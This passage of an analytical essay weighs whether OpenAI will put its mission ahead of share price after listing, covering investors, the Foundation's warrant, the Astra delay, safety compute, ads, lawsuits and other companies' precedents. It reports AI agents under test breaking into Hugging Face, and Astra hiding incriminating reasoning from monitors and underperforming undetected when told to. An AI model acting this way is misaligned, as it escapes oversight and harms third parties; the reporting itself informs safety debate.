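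The pressure may be greatest in the first months after the IPO. Companies going public usually bar employees from selling shares for up to about six months, so staff would see the price every day but be unable to sell. After that, they could sell some shares and put the money elsewhere. An engineer who has already paid for her house would worry less about a fall in the stock than a colleague whose savings are all in OpenAI, and may find it easier to argue for delaying a launch.

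### Investors who are also suppliers

Investors in OpenAI's latest funding round include Coatue, the fund manager T. Rowe Price, SoftBank, Sequoia, Founders Fund and Andreessen Horowitz, according to a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting (杨, 2026, *消息称 OpenAI 完成 110 亿美元首期新融资，估值 1.25 万亿美元*). OpenAI is also working with banks to sell shares to wealthy individuals and small investors.

How much a fall would hurt investors depends largely on when they bought. The funds that invested in 2024, at a valuation of $157 billion, would still have a large gain if the price halved tomorrow. Those that paid the November 2026 price would lose half their money. People who buy in the IPO will also have no earlier gains to offset a loss. These newer shareholders will probably be the first to object if OpenAI puts the mission ahead of profit.

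Some of the largest investors also sell OpenAI computing power. Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) reports that Nvidia's letter of intent to invest $100 billion became a $30 billion stake in early 2026. Nvidia also makes the chips that OpenAI's models run on. Microsoft has a large stake and a $250 billion computing contract with OpenAI. A higher share price makes these companies' stakes more valuable and helps OpenAI pay what it owes them.

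Shareholders that also sell to OpenAI, such as Nvidia and Microsoft, have different interests from an ordinary shareholder. If OpenAI trained fewer large models for safety reasons and spent $10 billion less on computing, a pension fund might welcome the saving, and the share price might even rise. Nvidia or Microsoft could still lose out, because they would sell less to OpenAI.

### The Foundation's stock and its warrant

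The OpenAI Foundation has to put the mission first, but most of its wealth is its OpenAI stake of close to $200 billion. A 10% fall in the share price would therefore reduce the charity's wealth by about $20 billion. OpenAI presents this link as a strength, because the company's success gives the Foundation more money for good causes.

When OpenAI completed the recapitalization, the Foundation pledged $25 billion to work on health and on protecting society from AI's risks. It could keep that pledge even if its stake lost 85% of its value, though it would have to sell most of its shares. A board that cares about what its money achieves should value the second hundred billion dollars less than the first, because it would fund the best projects first.

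The Foundation's warrant is more worrying. It requires the share price to rise tenfold over 15 years, or about 16.6% a year. If the price rose only eightfold, the Foundation's existing shares would be worth eight times as much, but the warrant would pay nothing. Critics say this rewards speed over caution. OpenAI answers that the warrant ties the Foundation's resources to the company's success.

The critics' argument about speed is weaker than it sounds. If the share price has roughly doubled since the recapitalization, it has to rise to about 4.7 times its current level by October 2040, or about 12% a year. If OpenAI paused for a year and its share price stood still, the required growth would rise to about 13% a year. A year's delay would therefore hardly affect the Foundation's chance of collecting, unless the delay let a competitor take the lead permanently.

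The critics have a better case about risk. Suppose the Foundation could choose between two plans when its shares were worth $130 billion, as they were at the recapitalization:

- A steady plan is certain to raise the share price eightfold, which makes the shares worth $1.04 trillion.
- A risky plan has an even chance of raising the price 14-fold or leaving it where it started. On average, the shares end up worth $975 billion.

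Without the warrant, the steady plan is worth $65 billion more on average. The warrant pays out only if the risky plan succeeds, which happens half the time. If that payout would be more than $130 billion, the risky plan is worth more on average. OpenAI has not published enough of the terms for outsiders to calculate what the warrant would pay.

Real choices are less clear than this, and the Foundation's directors are supposed to serve humanity rather than maximise the Foundation's investments. The safety rule also stops OpenAI Group's board from considering the warrant in safety decisions. But when deciding on prices, advertising or expansion, the directors who sit on both boards can tell themselves that the more ambitious plan also does more for charity.

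The Foundation could reduce the temptation by selling some of its stock after the IPO and investing the proceeds elsewhere. It would still control the company, and it would lose less if OpenAI's share price fell. But investors might take a large sale as a sign that the Foundation had lost confidence in OpenAI.

### Altman's missing shares

In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that he had no equity in OpenAI and that his pay was enough to cover his health insurance. He told Vanity Fair in 2026 that he still held no direct equity. Dina reported that he does have a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment by Y Combinator, the start-up investor he ran until 2019. The exposure is small, but leaving it out of his Senate answer made him easy to criticize.

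OpenAI has considered giving Altman equity. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that the company was discussing a 7% stake for him. Bret Taylor said the directors had discussed the idea but not specific figures, and Altman told employees that talk of a giant stake was untrue. At the valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 7% stake would be worth $87.5 billion. An 8% fall in the share price, as in the earlier example about halting a model, would cost him $7 billion.

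Altman now thinks refusing shares was a mistake. He told Vanity Fair that it had become a "big trust-destroying thing to not have equity", because most people do not think about the world that way. His explanation is plausible. When a chief executive owns shares, everyone knows at least one of his motives, but people who hear that the head of a trillion-dollar company owns none of it may wonder what he wants instead.

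But owning shares could help Altman reassure investors while giving everyone else a reason to trust him less. Investors like executives to own stock because it gives executives a reason to raise the price. Anyone relying on Altman's promise should want him to be able to ignore the price, and $87.5 billion of stock would make that harder.

He also has money in companies that do business with OpenAI:

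- Reddit agreed in May 2024 to supply data to OpenAI. Altman had owned almost 9% of Reddit shortly before it listed that year.
- OpenAI was in talks to buy electricity from Helion, a nuclear fusion company, the Wall Street Journal reported in June 2024. Altman had invested $375 million in Helion and stayed out of the negotiations.
- Cerebras, a chip company that supplies OpenAI, counted him among its early investors, as TechCrunch reported in January 2026.

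These stakes, which may have changed since, gain value when OpenAI buys more data, electricity and chips. They depend on its share price only indirectly, because OpenAI can buy more when investors value it highly. If OpenAI paused its largest training runs, Altman could lose money through its suppliers even if he owned no OpenAI shares. Staying out of negotiations, as he did with Helion, reduces the conflict of interest over a particular contract's terms. It does much less about the overall pace of OpenAI's spending, which a chief executive can hardly avoid deciding.

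Money may not be Altman's main motive anyway. He told Vanity Fair that it used to motivate him a lot, but that there is no more "stuff" he wants. When Guiducci asked whether he does the job for power, he said that "would be closer to true", and added that he wanted the most interesting and impactful job in the world, and to leave a mark. His candid answer makes his lack of shares less reassuring. Running OpenAI is so impactful because the company can afford to build the most advanced AI. If a low share price left it short of money, Altman would lose some of his influence, and if investors and employees turned against him, he could lose the job.

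Altman has also taken the company's value personally before. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman sometimes wishes OpenAI were public*, quotes him saying he wished critics who predicted OpenAI's collapse could short the stock, which means betting that the price will fall and losing money if it rises. "I would love to see them get burned on that," he said.

A chief executive without shares is probably somewhat freer to let the price fall, because he can approve a costly delay without giving up billions of dollars of his own. Most heads of large technology companies lack that advantage, and OpenAI would weaken Altman's promise by giving him an ordinary block of stock. But the people whose cooperation he needs do own shares, so he will feel much of the pressure through them. If the board wants to pay him more, it could use cash or tie the award to safety goals that outsiders can check.

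### What a low share price would cost the mission

Altman's view that the mission and strong returns are compatible is partly right. OpenAI thinks it needs hundreds of billions of dollars of computing power to build AGI, and investors supply that money because they expect a good return. But relying on investors also means that OpenAI cannot ignore its share price. If the price falls, OpenAI has to sell a larger part of the company to buy the same number of chips, which leaves its existing owners with a smaller share.

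OpenAI could probably sacrifice its share price once and still raise the money it needs. If it delayed a model by six months and its valuation halved, it could raise $20 billion by selling 3.2% of the company instead of 1.6%, provided that enough investors were willing to buy.

A lasting policy of giving up profit would be harder to finance. Investors would expect more sacrifices and pay less for the shares from the start, so OpenAI would have to dilute existing shareholders much more or scale back its plans. Scaling back would harm the mission only if humanity is better off with OpenAI at the front of the field, and the company and its critics already disagree about that.

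Putting the mission first can also reduce the amount of money OpenAI needs. If it stopped training its largest models, it would need fewer chips, though it would save money only if its contracts let it stop paying for them. Based on the terms in Anthropic's IPO filings, AIStockWire counts $441.7 billion of that company's computing contracts as non-cancelable. The cancellation terms of most of OpenAI's contracts are not public. If OpenAI has to pay for computers it isn't using, a long pause would leave it with those bills and no revenue from new models, and it might have to sell shares when their price was lowest.

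OpenAI can prepare for that while investors are still willing to pay a high price for its shares. It could keep enough cash to last through a year-long pause and negotiate the right to suspend its computing contracts for safety reasons. Both would cost money now, and the prospectus should give investors a much better idea of whether OpenAI has done either.

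## Has OpenAI given up money for its mission?

OpenAI has given up some money for safety, but there is no public case of it making a large sacrifice mainly for its mission. The closest case came in August 2026, when OpenAI held back its most capable model, Astra, and paused part of its training. In several other cases OpenAI may have put money first, though most of them have another plausible explanation.

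OpenAI's statements about its priorities are weak evidence, because its competitors make similar ones. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), an analysis for the AI Now Institute, quotes Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all claiming to work for humanity.

A decision supports Altman's promise only if it cost OpenAI money and the mission explains it better than legal requirements, concern for the company's reputation or ordinary business reasons do. For example, if a court ordered OpenAI to withdraw a profitable feature, the lost revenue would not show that the company puts its mission first. A decision counts against the promise if OpenAI made or saved money at the mission's expense and money best explains the decision.

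### Holding back Astra

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face. After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for its successes through automatic scoring.

OpenAI then found a problem with Astra, which had played no part in the break-in. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. A model is at that level if it can do either of the following:

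- find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help;
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Announced that its largest planned training run was still on hold |
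| 28 August | Restarted a large run for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | Confirmed the Critical rating and judged its safeguards good enough for release |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra to selected organizations, with paying customers to follow within days |

OpenAI used the time partly to measure what Astra could do. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them to run commands on the computer running it. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

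OpenAI also tested whether Astra would stay within its limits. Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into forbidden hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave both models the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in and planted decoy targets. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went for the decoys 56% of the time, while Astra never did.

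### What the delay cost

OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total cost. It estimated that its new monitoring takes computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. OpenAI will keep paying for monitoring long after the delay, because when it released Astra, it extended this kind of monitoring to customers whose copies of the model use tools, "with significant compute cost" (*Safety overview*, 2026).

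The cost of releasing Astra late is harder to estimate because OpenAI had never published a release date, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted. Astra came out 27 days after OpenAI announced the pause, when the company was earning about $110 million a day. If Astra eventually raised revenue by 10%, a 27-day delay would have cost roughly $300 million, or 3% of a quarter's revenue. The true figure could easily be several times higher or lower.

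OpenAI also limited what it sold. It gave only a small group of testers Astra's most advanced hacking functions at first, although Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity as a vital source of income and that selling it is one of the new head of revenue's main tasks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also block some legitimate work by organizations trying to protect themselves.

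So the delay did cost money. Whether OpenAI accepted that cost for its mission is less clear.

The law partly explains the decision. OpenAI Group's directors already had a duty to consider only the mission on safety issues, so a board that took the decision seriously could not favour revenue. California's AI safety law, SB 53, explains less. It fines developers for breaking the safety framework they publish to comply with it, but the maximum of $1 million per violation is less than OpenAI earns in 15 minutes. The document OpenAI published for this purpose in May 2026 is also separate from its Preparedness Framework and narrower. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), it leaves out the Preparedness Framework's commitment to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level.

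Concern for its reputation is a stronger rival explanation. OpenAI had just admitted that its agents had hacked another company. If a more capable model had done the same a month later, OpenAI could have lost customers and faced much harsher treatment from regulators. Banks and other companies that buy security products have good reason to avoid a supplier that cannot control its own models. Even a company that cared only about profit might have waited a few weeks.

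But it might not have gone as far as OpenAI did. Axios wrote that this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models because of hacking risks. Anthropic had dropped its own commitment to pause training in February, arguing that a pause by one careful developer could leave the world less safe. OpenAI could have made the same argument against a delay. The delay is therefore modest evidence that Altman will keep his promise, and stronger evidence that the safety rule works.

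OpenAI's critics have two main objections to how the delay ended, one of which is that OpenAI improvised. Its Preparedness Framework contains no safeguards for Critical models, because OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached that level. OpenAI rated Astra Critical, restarted the large training run and prepared the release without adding them. On 18 August, it announced that it would revise the framework, last updated in April 2025.

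The other objection is that Astra is harder to supervise than Sol. OpenAI monitors a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over this text and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to perform badly on purpose, it could do so without being noticed. Not For Private Gain cites a report in The Information that OpenAI made Astra smarter and cheaper to run with a technique that also makes it harder to monitor. If the report is accurate, OpenAI accepted weaker oversight for a better and cheaper product, which would count against the promise.

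OpenAI replies that these results come mostly from tests where it told the model to evade its monitors. In other tests, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters the company would need to strengthen its monitoring, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Anthropic, Meta and Google also announced updates to their leading models that week. There is no evidence that OpenAI chose its release date to keep up with them, but another month of testing would have cost OpenAI much more than the first month did.

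### Two earlier delays

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had already delayed some releases. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, about three months before the Astra delay. He said that besides making two formal requests, the committee had held up models "many other times" with questions or requests for data. He also testified that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

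These delays could be better evidence than Astra's because they came before the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI had less reason to worry about its reputation. But OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Kolter's description would fit both a two-day wait for a missing test result and a three-month wait during a race with Google. The committee is also not publicly known to have blocked a release permanently.

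The absence of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee. It could also mean that the committee has never asked for anything expensive.

### Postponing the stock market listing

Altman has presented the delay to OpenAI's IPO as a safety decision. On 11 September 2026 he told Fortune that recent events in AI safety made this "an ill-advised moment to go public". Ma reported the next day that Altman had said he was happy to delay the IPO to do what safety required. *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) called his answer the first on-the-record confirmation that there would be no IPO in 2026.

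The dates make safety an unlikely explanation for how the delay began:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early June | OpenAI files confidentially for an IPO |
| 25 June | The New York Times reports that OpenAI is leaning towards 2027 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in |
| 19 August | CNBC reports that Sarah Friar, the finance chief, has told staff to expect a listing in 2027 or sooner |
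| 12 September | Fortune publishes Altman's statement that it will not be 2026 |
| By 1 December | EconoTimes reports a move to the first half of 2027 |

OpenAI was already leaning towards going public in 2027 almost four weeks before it disclosed the break-in. A top consideration in June, Ma writes, was the IPO of Elon Musk's SpaceX, which had raised $85 billion. SpaceX's shares jumped, then quickly tumbled. The war in Iran and high oil prices had also unsettled markets. OpenAI had signalled that it might wait for a higher price.

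Safety concerns may still have made the delay firmer. In August, Friar left open the possibility of an IPO in 2026, and three weeks later Altman ruled it out. During those three weeks, OpenAI gave Astra its Critical rating, and an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about the whole industry.

But OpenAI's finances also gave it reasons to wait. On 8 September Friar told a Goldman Sachs conference that OpenAI's annualized revenue had grown 20% from June to July. A company growing that fast can expect a better price if it waits. The same month, OpenAI had to lower the revenue figure it had given investors in August. After that correction, its executives had good reason to check their other figures before putting them in a prospectus.

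Legal trouble was another reason. *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (Scripps News, 2026) reported the filing on 9 June and described OpenAI as the third large AI company racing to list. Within days, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reported that 42 state attorneys general were investigating how OpenAI handled user safety, personal data and child protection. A prospectus would have had to describe that investigation as a risk.

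Investor demand probably explains less of Altman's September statement, because OpenAI's difficulties with its private funding round became public only later. Those difficulties do help explain why OpenAI might not want to hurry back to the market.

It is also unclear what the delay cost OpenAI. Anthropic raised a very large sum in 2026, and OpenAI gave up the chance to do the same, but it may also have avoided selling shares at a bad time. Altman told Fortune that "we don't feel pressure on that", and if that is true, he did not give up much by waiting.

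OpenAI's delay in going public is weak evidence that Altman will keep his promise. Staying private helps OpenAI act on safety, since it can pause a model without worrying about a daily share price. But it also postpones the situation in which he promised to put the mission first, along with the disclosures that would let the public judge whether he had. A further delay in 2027 would be stronger evidence if investors were eager to buy and OpenAI turned them away because of an unsolved safety problem.

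### The promised 20% of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team had received 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power.

The gap looks enormous, but the two percentages may not measure the same thing. OpenAI promised a share of the computing power it had in mid-2023, and its total has grown since. The words "over four years" are also ambiguous. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023:

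- If the promise meant 20 units for the team throughout the four years, then 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power would be enough only if the total had grown to between 1,000 and 2,000 units.
- If the promise meant 20 units spread over four years, or five units a year, the total would have to be between 250 and 500 units.

The team lasted less than a year. OpenAI's computing power is very unlikely to have grown tenfold in that time, so it broke its promise on the first reading, though it might have come close to keeping it on the second. Most people who read the announcement in 2023 probably understood it the first way, and OpenAI did nothing to correct them.

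OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, resigned and wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman publicly agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its other research groups. This does not account for the missing computing power, because OpenAI could have given the promised share to those groups and published the figure.

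This case counts most clearly against Altman's promise. OpenAI had committed a specific amount of computing power, the work was central to its mission, and no law required it. OpenAI could use the computing power it did not give the team for products and for training more capable models. The best alternative explanation is that the researchers could not have used that much, but Leike's complaint about shortages makes this hard to believe.

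OpenAI has since spent more on some kinds of safety. Its monitoring in 2026 uses a lot of computing power, and the company gave safety research priority when it moved paused projects to more secure systems. But monitoring protects OpenAI from another embarrassing break-in, while long-term research on controlling future AI won't bring in revenue soon. OpenAI has not published what share of its computing power now goes to that research.

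Outsiders also cannot easily tell how many people work on it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI broke up the team assessing catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

Altman told an audience at Harvard in 2024 that he thought of advertising as a last resort for OpenAI. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in the United States on ChatGPT's free plan and its cheapest paid plan. It began the test in February.

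OpenAI tells critics that advertising serves the mission by paying for access for people who cannot afford a more expensive subscription. Each question to ChatGPT costs OpenAI money, so without advertising it would have to limit free use more tightly or find the money elsewhere. OpenAI promised to label the advertisements, to keep them from influencing answers, and not to sell users' conversations to advertisers. It also said it would not show them to users under 18 or beside sensitive subjects such as health and politics.

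The argument about access is serious. If the mission is for AI to benefit everyone, a free service with advertisements may do more for it than a $20 subscription without them. The restrictions also cost OpenAI some revenue, because companies selling medicines or health insurance would pay well to reach people asking about their symptoms. But that sacrifice is probably small, and a company worried about its reputation would make it too.

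The economist Zoë Hitzig, who resigned from OpenAI when the test began, worried that the company would later loosen its limits on advertisements. In an essay for the New York Times, she compared OpenAI to Facebook, which made promises about users' data early on and then weakened them as its advertising business grew. She argued that once advertising brings in billions of dollars, each extra minute people spend in ChatGPT is worth money, and a rule that limits advertisements costs the company more every year.

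Altman accepted ads, despite his reluctance, when OpenAI needed revenue. That doesn't show that the company put money ahead of its mission, because it had a plausible reason to think ads would serve both. Its restrictions on ads will be a better test of his promise after it goes public, when relaxing one could raise revenue in a disappointing quarter.

### The states' lawsuits

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, nine days after Vanity Fair published Altman's promise. Florida had sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026), the states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI faces more than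 a dozen private lawsuits over similar harms.

OpenAI answers that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for all AI companies. It introduced parental controls in September 2025 and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "partially compliant" with its promise to California to keep reducing risks to teenagers and others, because it has taken these steps but child safety experts have questioned them.

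These lawsuits are not yet evidence that OpenAI chose money over its mission. The allegations are unproven, and even if ChatGPT did serious harm, the cause could have been poor testing or a failure to foresee how unwell people would use it. To meet the test, the states would need to show that OpenAI knew about a particular danger, could have reduced it, and chose not to in order to protect use or revenue. Internal emails could show that, and the lawsuits may force OpenAI to hand them over.

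The protections OpenAI has introduced are weak evidence in its favour for a similar reason. Some of them probably cost OpenAI money by reducing how much teenagers use ChatGPT. But OpenAI introduced them while facing lawsuits and investigations, which gave it strong legal reasons to act.

### Three dismissed safety researchers

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026) that OpenAI had investigated them and concluded that they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information.

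The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an independent organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged other employees from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

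Whether the dismissals went against OpenAI's mission depends on what the researchers shared with METR, and OpenAI has not published enough of its findings for outsiders to tell. Most companies, including those that take safety seriously, would have dismissed researchers for passing on trade secrets that METR did not need. But if the researchers told METR about a danger that OpenAI preferred to keep quiet, the dismissals protected the company and harmed its mission.

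The financial effect is also indirect. Dismissing three people saves almost nothing, but an unfavourable METR assessment could delay a product or worry investors before an IPO. A fair test would be whether OpenAI's remaining staff can still give outside evaluators bad news.

OpenAI has since given those evaluators more access. Five weeks after the dismissals, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would begin assessing the company's models and safeguards from inside it. OpenAI's rules for the assessments cover discussions with employees, disputes and the publication of results. This partly addresses the researchers' fear, though it doesn't show whether OpenAI treated them fairly.

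### Not For Private Gain's assessment

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain published the most detailed public account of how well OpenAI has kept its restructuring agreements. Its authors opposed the restructuring and work for groups that campaign on AI safety, but they gave OpenAI credit in many places. They rated it on 20 commitments:

| Rating | Number | Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Headquarters in California; the Foundation's control through Class N shares; the same mission for both organizations; publishing the Charter; the SSC's power to require safeguards or halt releases |
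| Presumed compliant | 8 | Foundation directors' duties; charitable assets held in California; the Foundation's approval of major changes; the SSC's oversight and contractual rights; its chair's access to board meetings; meetings with the attorneys general; 21 days' notice of major changes; yearly training for directors |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission on safety issues; giving the Foundation staff and resources; a majority of independent directors |
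| Uncertain | 1 | Conflict-of-interest policies and committees of independent directors |
| To be determined | 2 | A second director who serves only the Foundation; a yearly public report on the mission |

OpenAI met one of the two open commitments when Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board on 9 September.

Thirteen of the 20 ratings were favourable, but "presumed compliant" mostly means that the group saw no sign of a breach. For example, OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the SSC its rights, so the group could not check whether it is still in force. Most of the commitments that OpenAI clearly kept, such as keeping a headquarters in San Francisco and a Charter on its website, also cost it very little. OpenAI scored worse on commitments that could be expensive to keep, such as those on safety decisions, protecting teenagers and paying for staff to oversee the company.

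The rating on safety is based mainly on the Hugging Face break-in. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to one of its tests on 27 June but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The tests ran without the chain-of-thought monitoring that OpenAI had publicly called important in March. OpenAI took about a week to realize that its models were behind the attack, and realized it only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

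OpenAI saved computing power by leaving the monitors off, and it saved time by continuing the test. That fits the critics' view that it put speed first. But there is no public evidence that anyone weighed the risk against these savings and chose the savings. Staff may have underestimated what the agents could do. OpenAI has said that the SSC is overseeing the investigation, but the committee's role is otherwise unknown.

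The group doubts the directors' independence because six of the Foundation's ten directors at the time had business ties to OpenAI or its market. It concedes that OpenAI meets the independence requirement on a narrow definition, since Altman is the only director who works for the company. It also notes an outside watchdog's complaint that OpenAI broke SB 53 when it released the model GPT-5.3-Codex in February. OpenAI disputes that claim.

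Not For Private Gain praised the Foundation's choice of charitable causes, including curing diseases and protecting society from AI's risks, and several of the people hired to lead the work, but it found the spending slow. In March 2026, the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, about 0.5% of its wealth. American law would require a private foundation of its size to spend about 5%, or $10 billion. That comparison is a little unfair, because nearly all of the Foundation's wealth is in shares that it cannot yet sell on an exchange, and a new charity would struggle to spend $10 billion well in a year.

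In June 2026, the OpenAI Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appear to have contributed company money. If OpenAI Group would otherwise have paid, the Foundation saved the business money and had less left for its own charitable work. Not For Private Gain raises the same concern about OpenAI's proposal that AI companies give the US government 5% of their shares. OpenAI has not said whether its 5% would come from new shares, which would dilute every owner, or from the Foundation's stake.

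Neither OpenAI nor the attorneys general appear to have replied directly and publicly to the assessment. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the agreement would ensure "safety will be prioritized", and his office is now investigating the break-in. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, the US Federal Trade Commission demanded on 14 October that OpenAI hand over documents about its safety incidents. OpenAI has asked California's governor to strengthen SB 53 with independent audits and shutdown controls. Such rules would cost both OpenAI and its competitors money, so supporting them is a smaller sacrifice than adopting them alone.

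### The missing report on the mission

OpenAI Group had not published its first required yearly report on the mission when Not For Private Gain wrote its assessment. The first anniversary of the recapitalization passed on 28 October 2026, apparently without a report.

Not For Private Gain wants it to cover eight topics, including how the SSC has used its powers, how much staff and money the committee has, and how directors handle conflicts between their two boards. The group asks for specific numbers on staff and money so that the public can see whether they grow as the risks do.

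OpenAI could answer several of the open questions about its priorities by publishing a few pages. It knows how long the SSC's two formal delays lasted, what they cost, and what share of its computing power goes to long-term safety research. Altman promised more than the law requires on decisions outside safety, such as those on prices, access or advertising. There is no clear public example of the directors choosing the less profitable option for the mission's sake in such a decision, but OpenAI could describe any that exist.

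## Have other companies kept such promises after listing?

Some companies have kept such promises after listing, mostly where other shareholders could not vote the promise down and keeping it required little sacrifice. Google's founders and the foundation behind the drug company Novo Nordisk held enough votes to resist investors, but they also used that power for ordinary business aims. Etsy's managers lacked that voting power, and the company gave up its certification as a socially responsible business seven months after an activist investor made its campaign public. Anthropic, the closest comparison, has been publicly traded only since November 2026.

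### Google's founders kept the votes

Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, put a letter to investors in its 2004 prospectus. It began, "Google is not a conventional company. We do not intend to become one." Altman similarly told Vanity Fair that OpenAI will not be like other public companies. Page and Brin said they would accept uneven quarterly results, not forecast quarterly profits, and do good things for the world even at some short-term cost. The prospectus also included the motto "Don't Be Evil", which ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) points out had no legal force.

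This was a mild version of putting a mission first, because the founders argued that doing good would also serve shareholders in the long run and never asked them to accept a permanently lower share price.

Page and Brin also made sure that other shareholders could not overrule them. Their shares carried ten votes each, and the shares on sale carried one. After the listing, Page, Brin and the chief executive, Eric Schmidt, had 37.6% of the votes, and executives and directors as a group had 61.4%. In 2014 Google began issuing shares with no votes, so that it could pay staff and buy companies without weakening the founders' control. The two founders still have about half the votes.

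Google has kept its promise about forecasts for more than 20 years. It also made at least one decision that fits its promise to do good. In 2010, after hackers in China attacked it, Google stopped censoring its Chinese search results and lost most of its search business there. China supplied only a small part of its revenue, so Google gave up little in the short term. By 2018 it was developing a new censored search engine for China, but it dropped the project after employees and politicians objected.

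Investors could still put pressure on Alphabet, Google's parent company. Its shares fell 39% in 2022. That November the hedge fund TCI, which owned about $6 billion of them, publicly demanded lower costs, though it had no chance of outvoting the founders. Two months later Alphabet cut 12,000 jobs, about 6% of its workforce. It may have done so for its own reasons, since Meta, Amazon and Microsoft were also dismissing thousands of people. But founder control clearly did not make Alphabet's managers indifferent to the share price.

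The protection from investors that Page and Brin had given themselves also did not hold Google to its ethical promises. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract, Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons. It removed the pledge in February 2025, though no shareholder vote had forced it to. Nobody had the power to hold the founders to their letter.

### Etsy had no one to block investors

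Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade and vintage goods, listed in April 2015 at $16 a share. It was a certified B Corporation, a label that the nonprofit B Lab gives to companies that meet its social and environmental standards. The label is separate from the PBC legal form. Etsy warned investors that it might favour its community of buyers and sellers over short-term profit.

Each Etsy share had one vote, and no single shareholder controlled the company. The share price nearly doubled on the first day of trading, but by the spring of 2017 it was about a third below the IPO price.

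On 2 May 2017 a hedge fund called black-and-white Capital announced that it owned about 2% of Etsy and wanted big changes. Etsy replaced its chief executive the same day and cut 80 jobs. The investment firms TPG and Dragoneer then disclosed a combined stake of about 8%. Further cuts in June brought the total to roughly 230 jobs, or 22% of the staff. The directors must have decided on the first changes before the fund's announcement, so Etsy's poor results probably mattered as well as investor pressure.

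Etsy then announced in November 2017 that it would let its B Lab certification lapse rather than become a public benefit corporation. B Lab required companies to adopt that form where their state offered it. Delaware law at the time required the holders of two-thirds of the shares to approve the change, and no listed company had ever made that change.

Etsy's share price nearly doubled under its new management by the end of 2017 and passed $200 in 2021. The management's effect on sellers is harder to judge, because Etsy raised its commission from 3.5% to 5% in 2018 but also brought them more customers. A defender of the changes could reasonably say that a shrinking marketplace would have done little to support anyone's livelihood.

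Etsy's case still shows how few shares investors may need to put pressure on a board. The activist and the two firms together held about a tenth of the company, far too little to elect a board on their own, but the directors knew that other disappointed shareholders might vote with them. OpenAI Group's directors would face much less of this danger, because the Foundation's Class N shares give it the sole right to appoint them.

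### Novo Nordisk's foundation replaced the board

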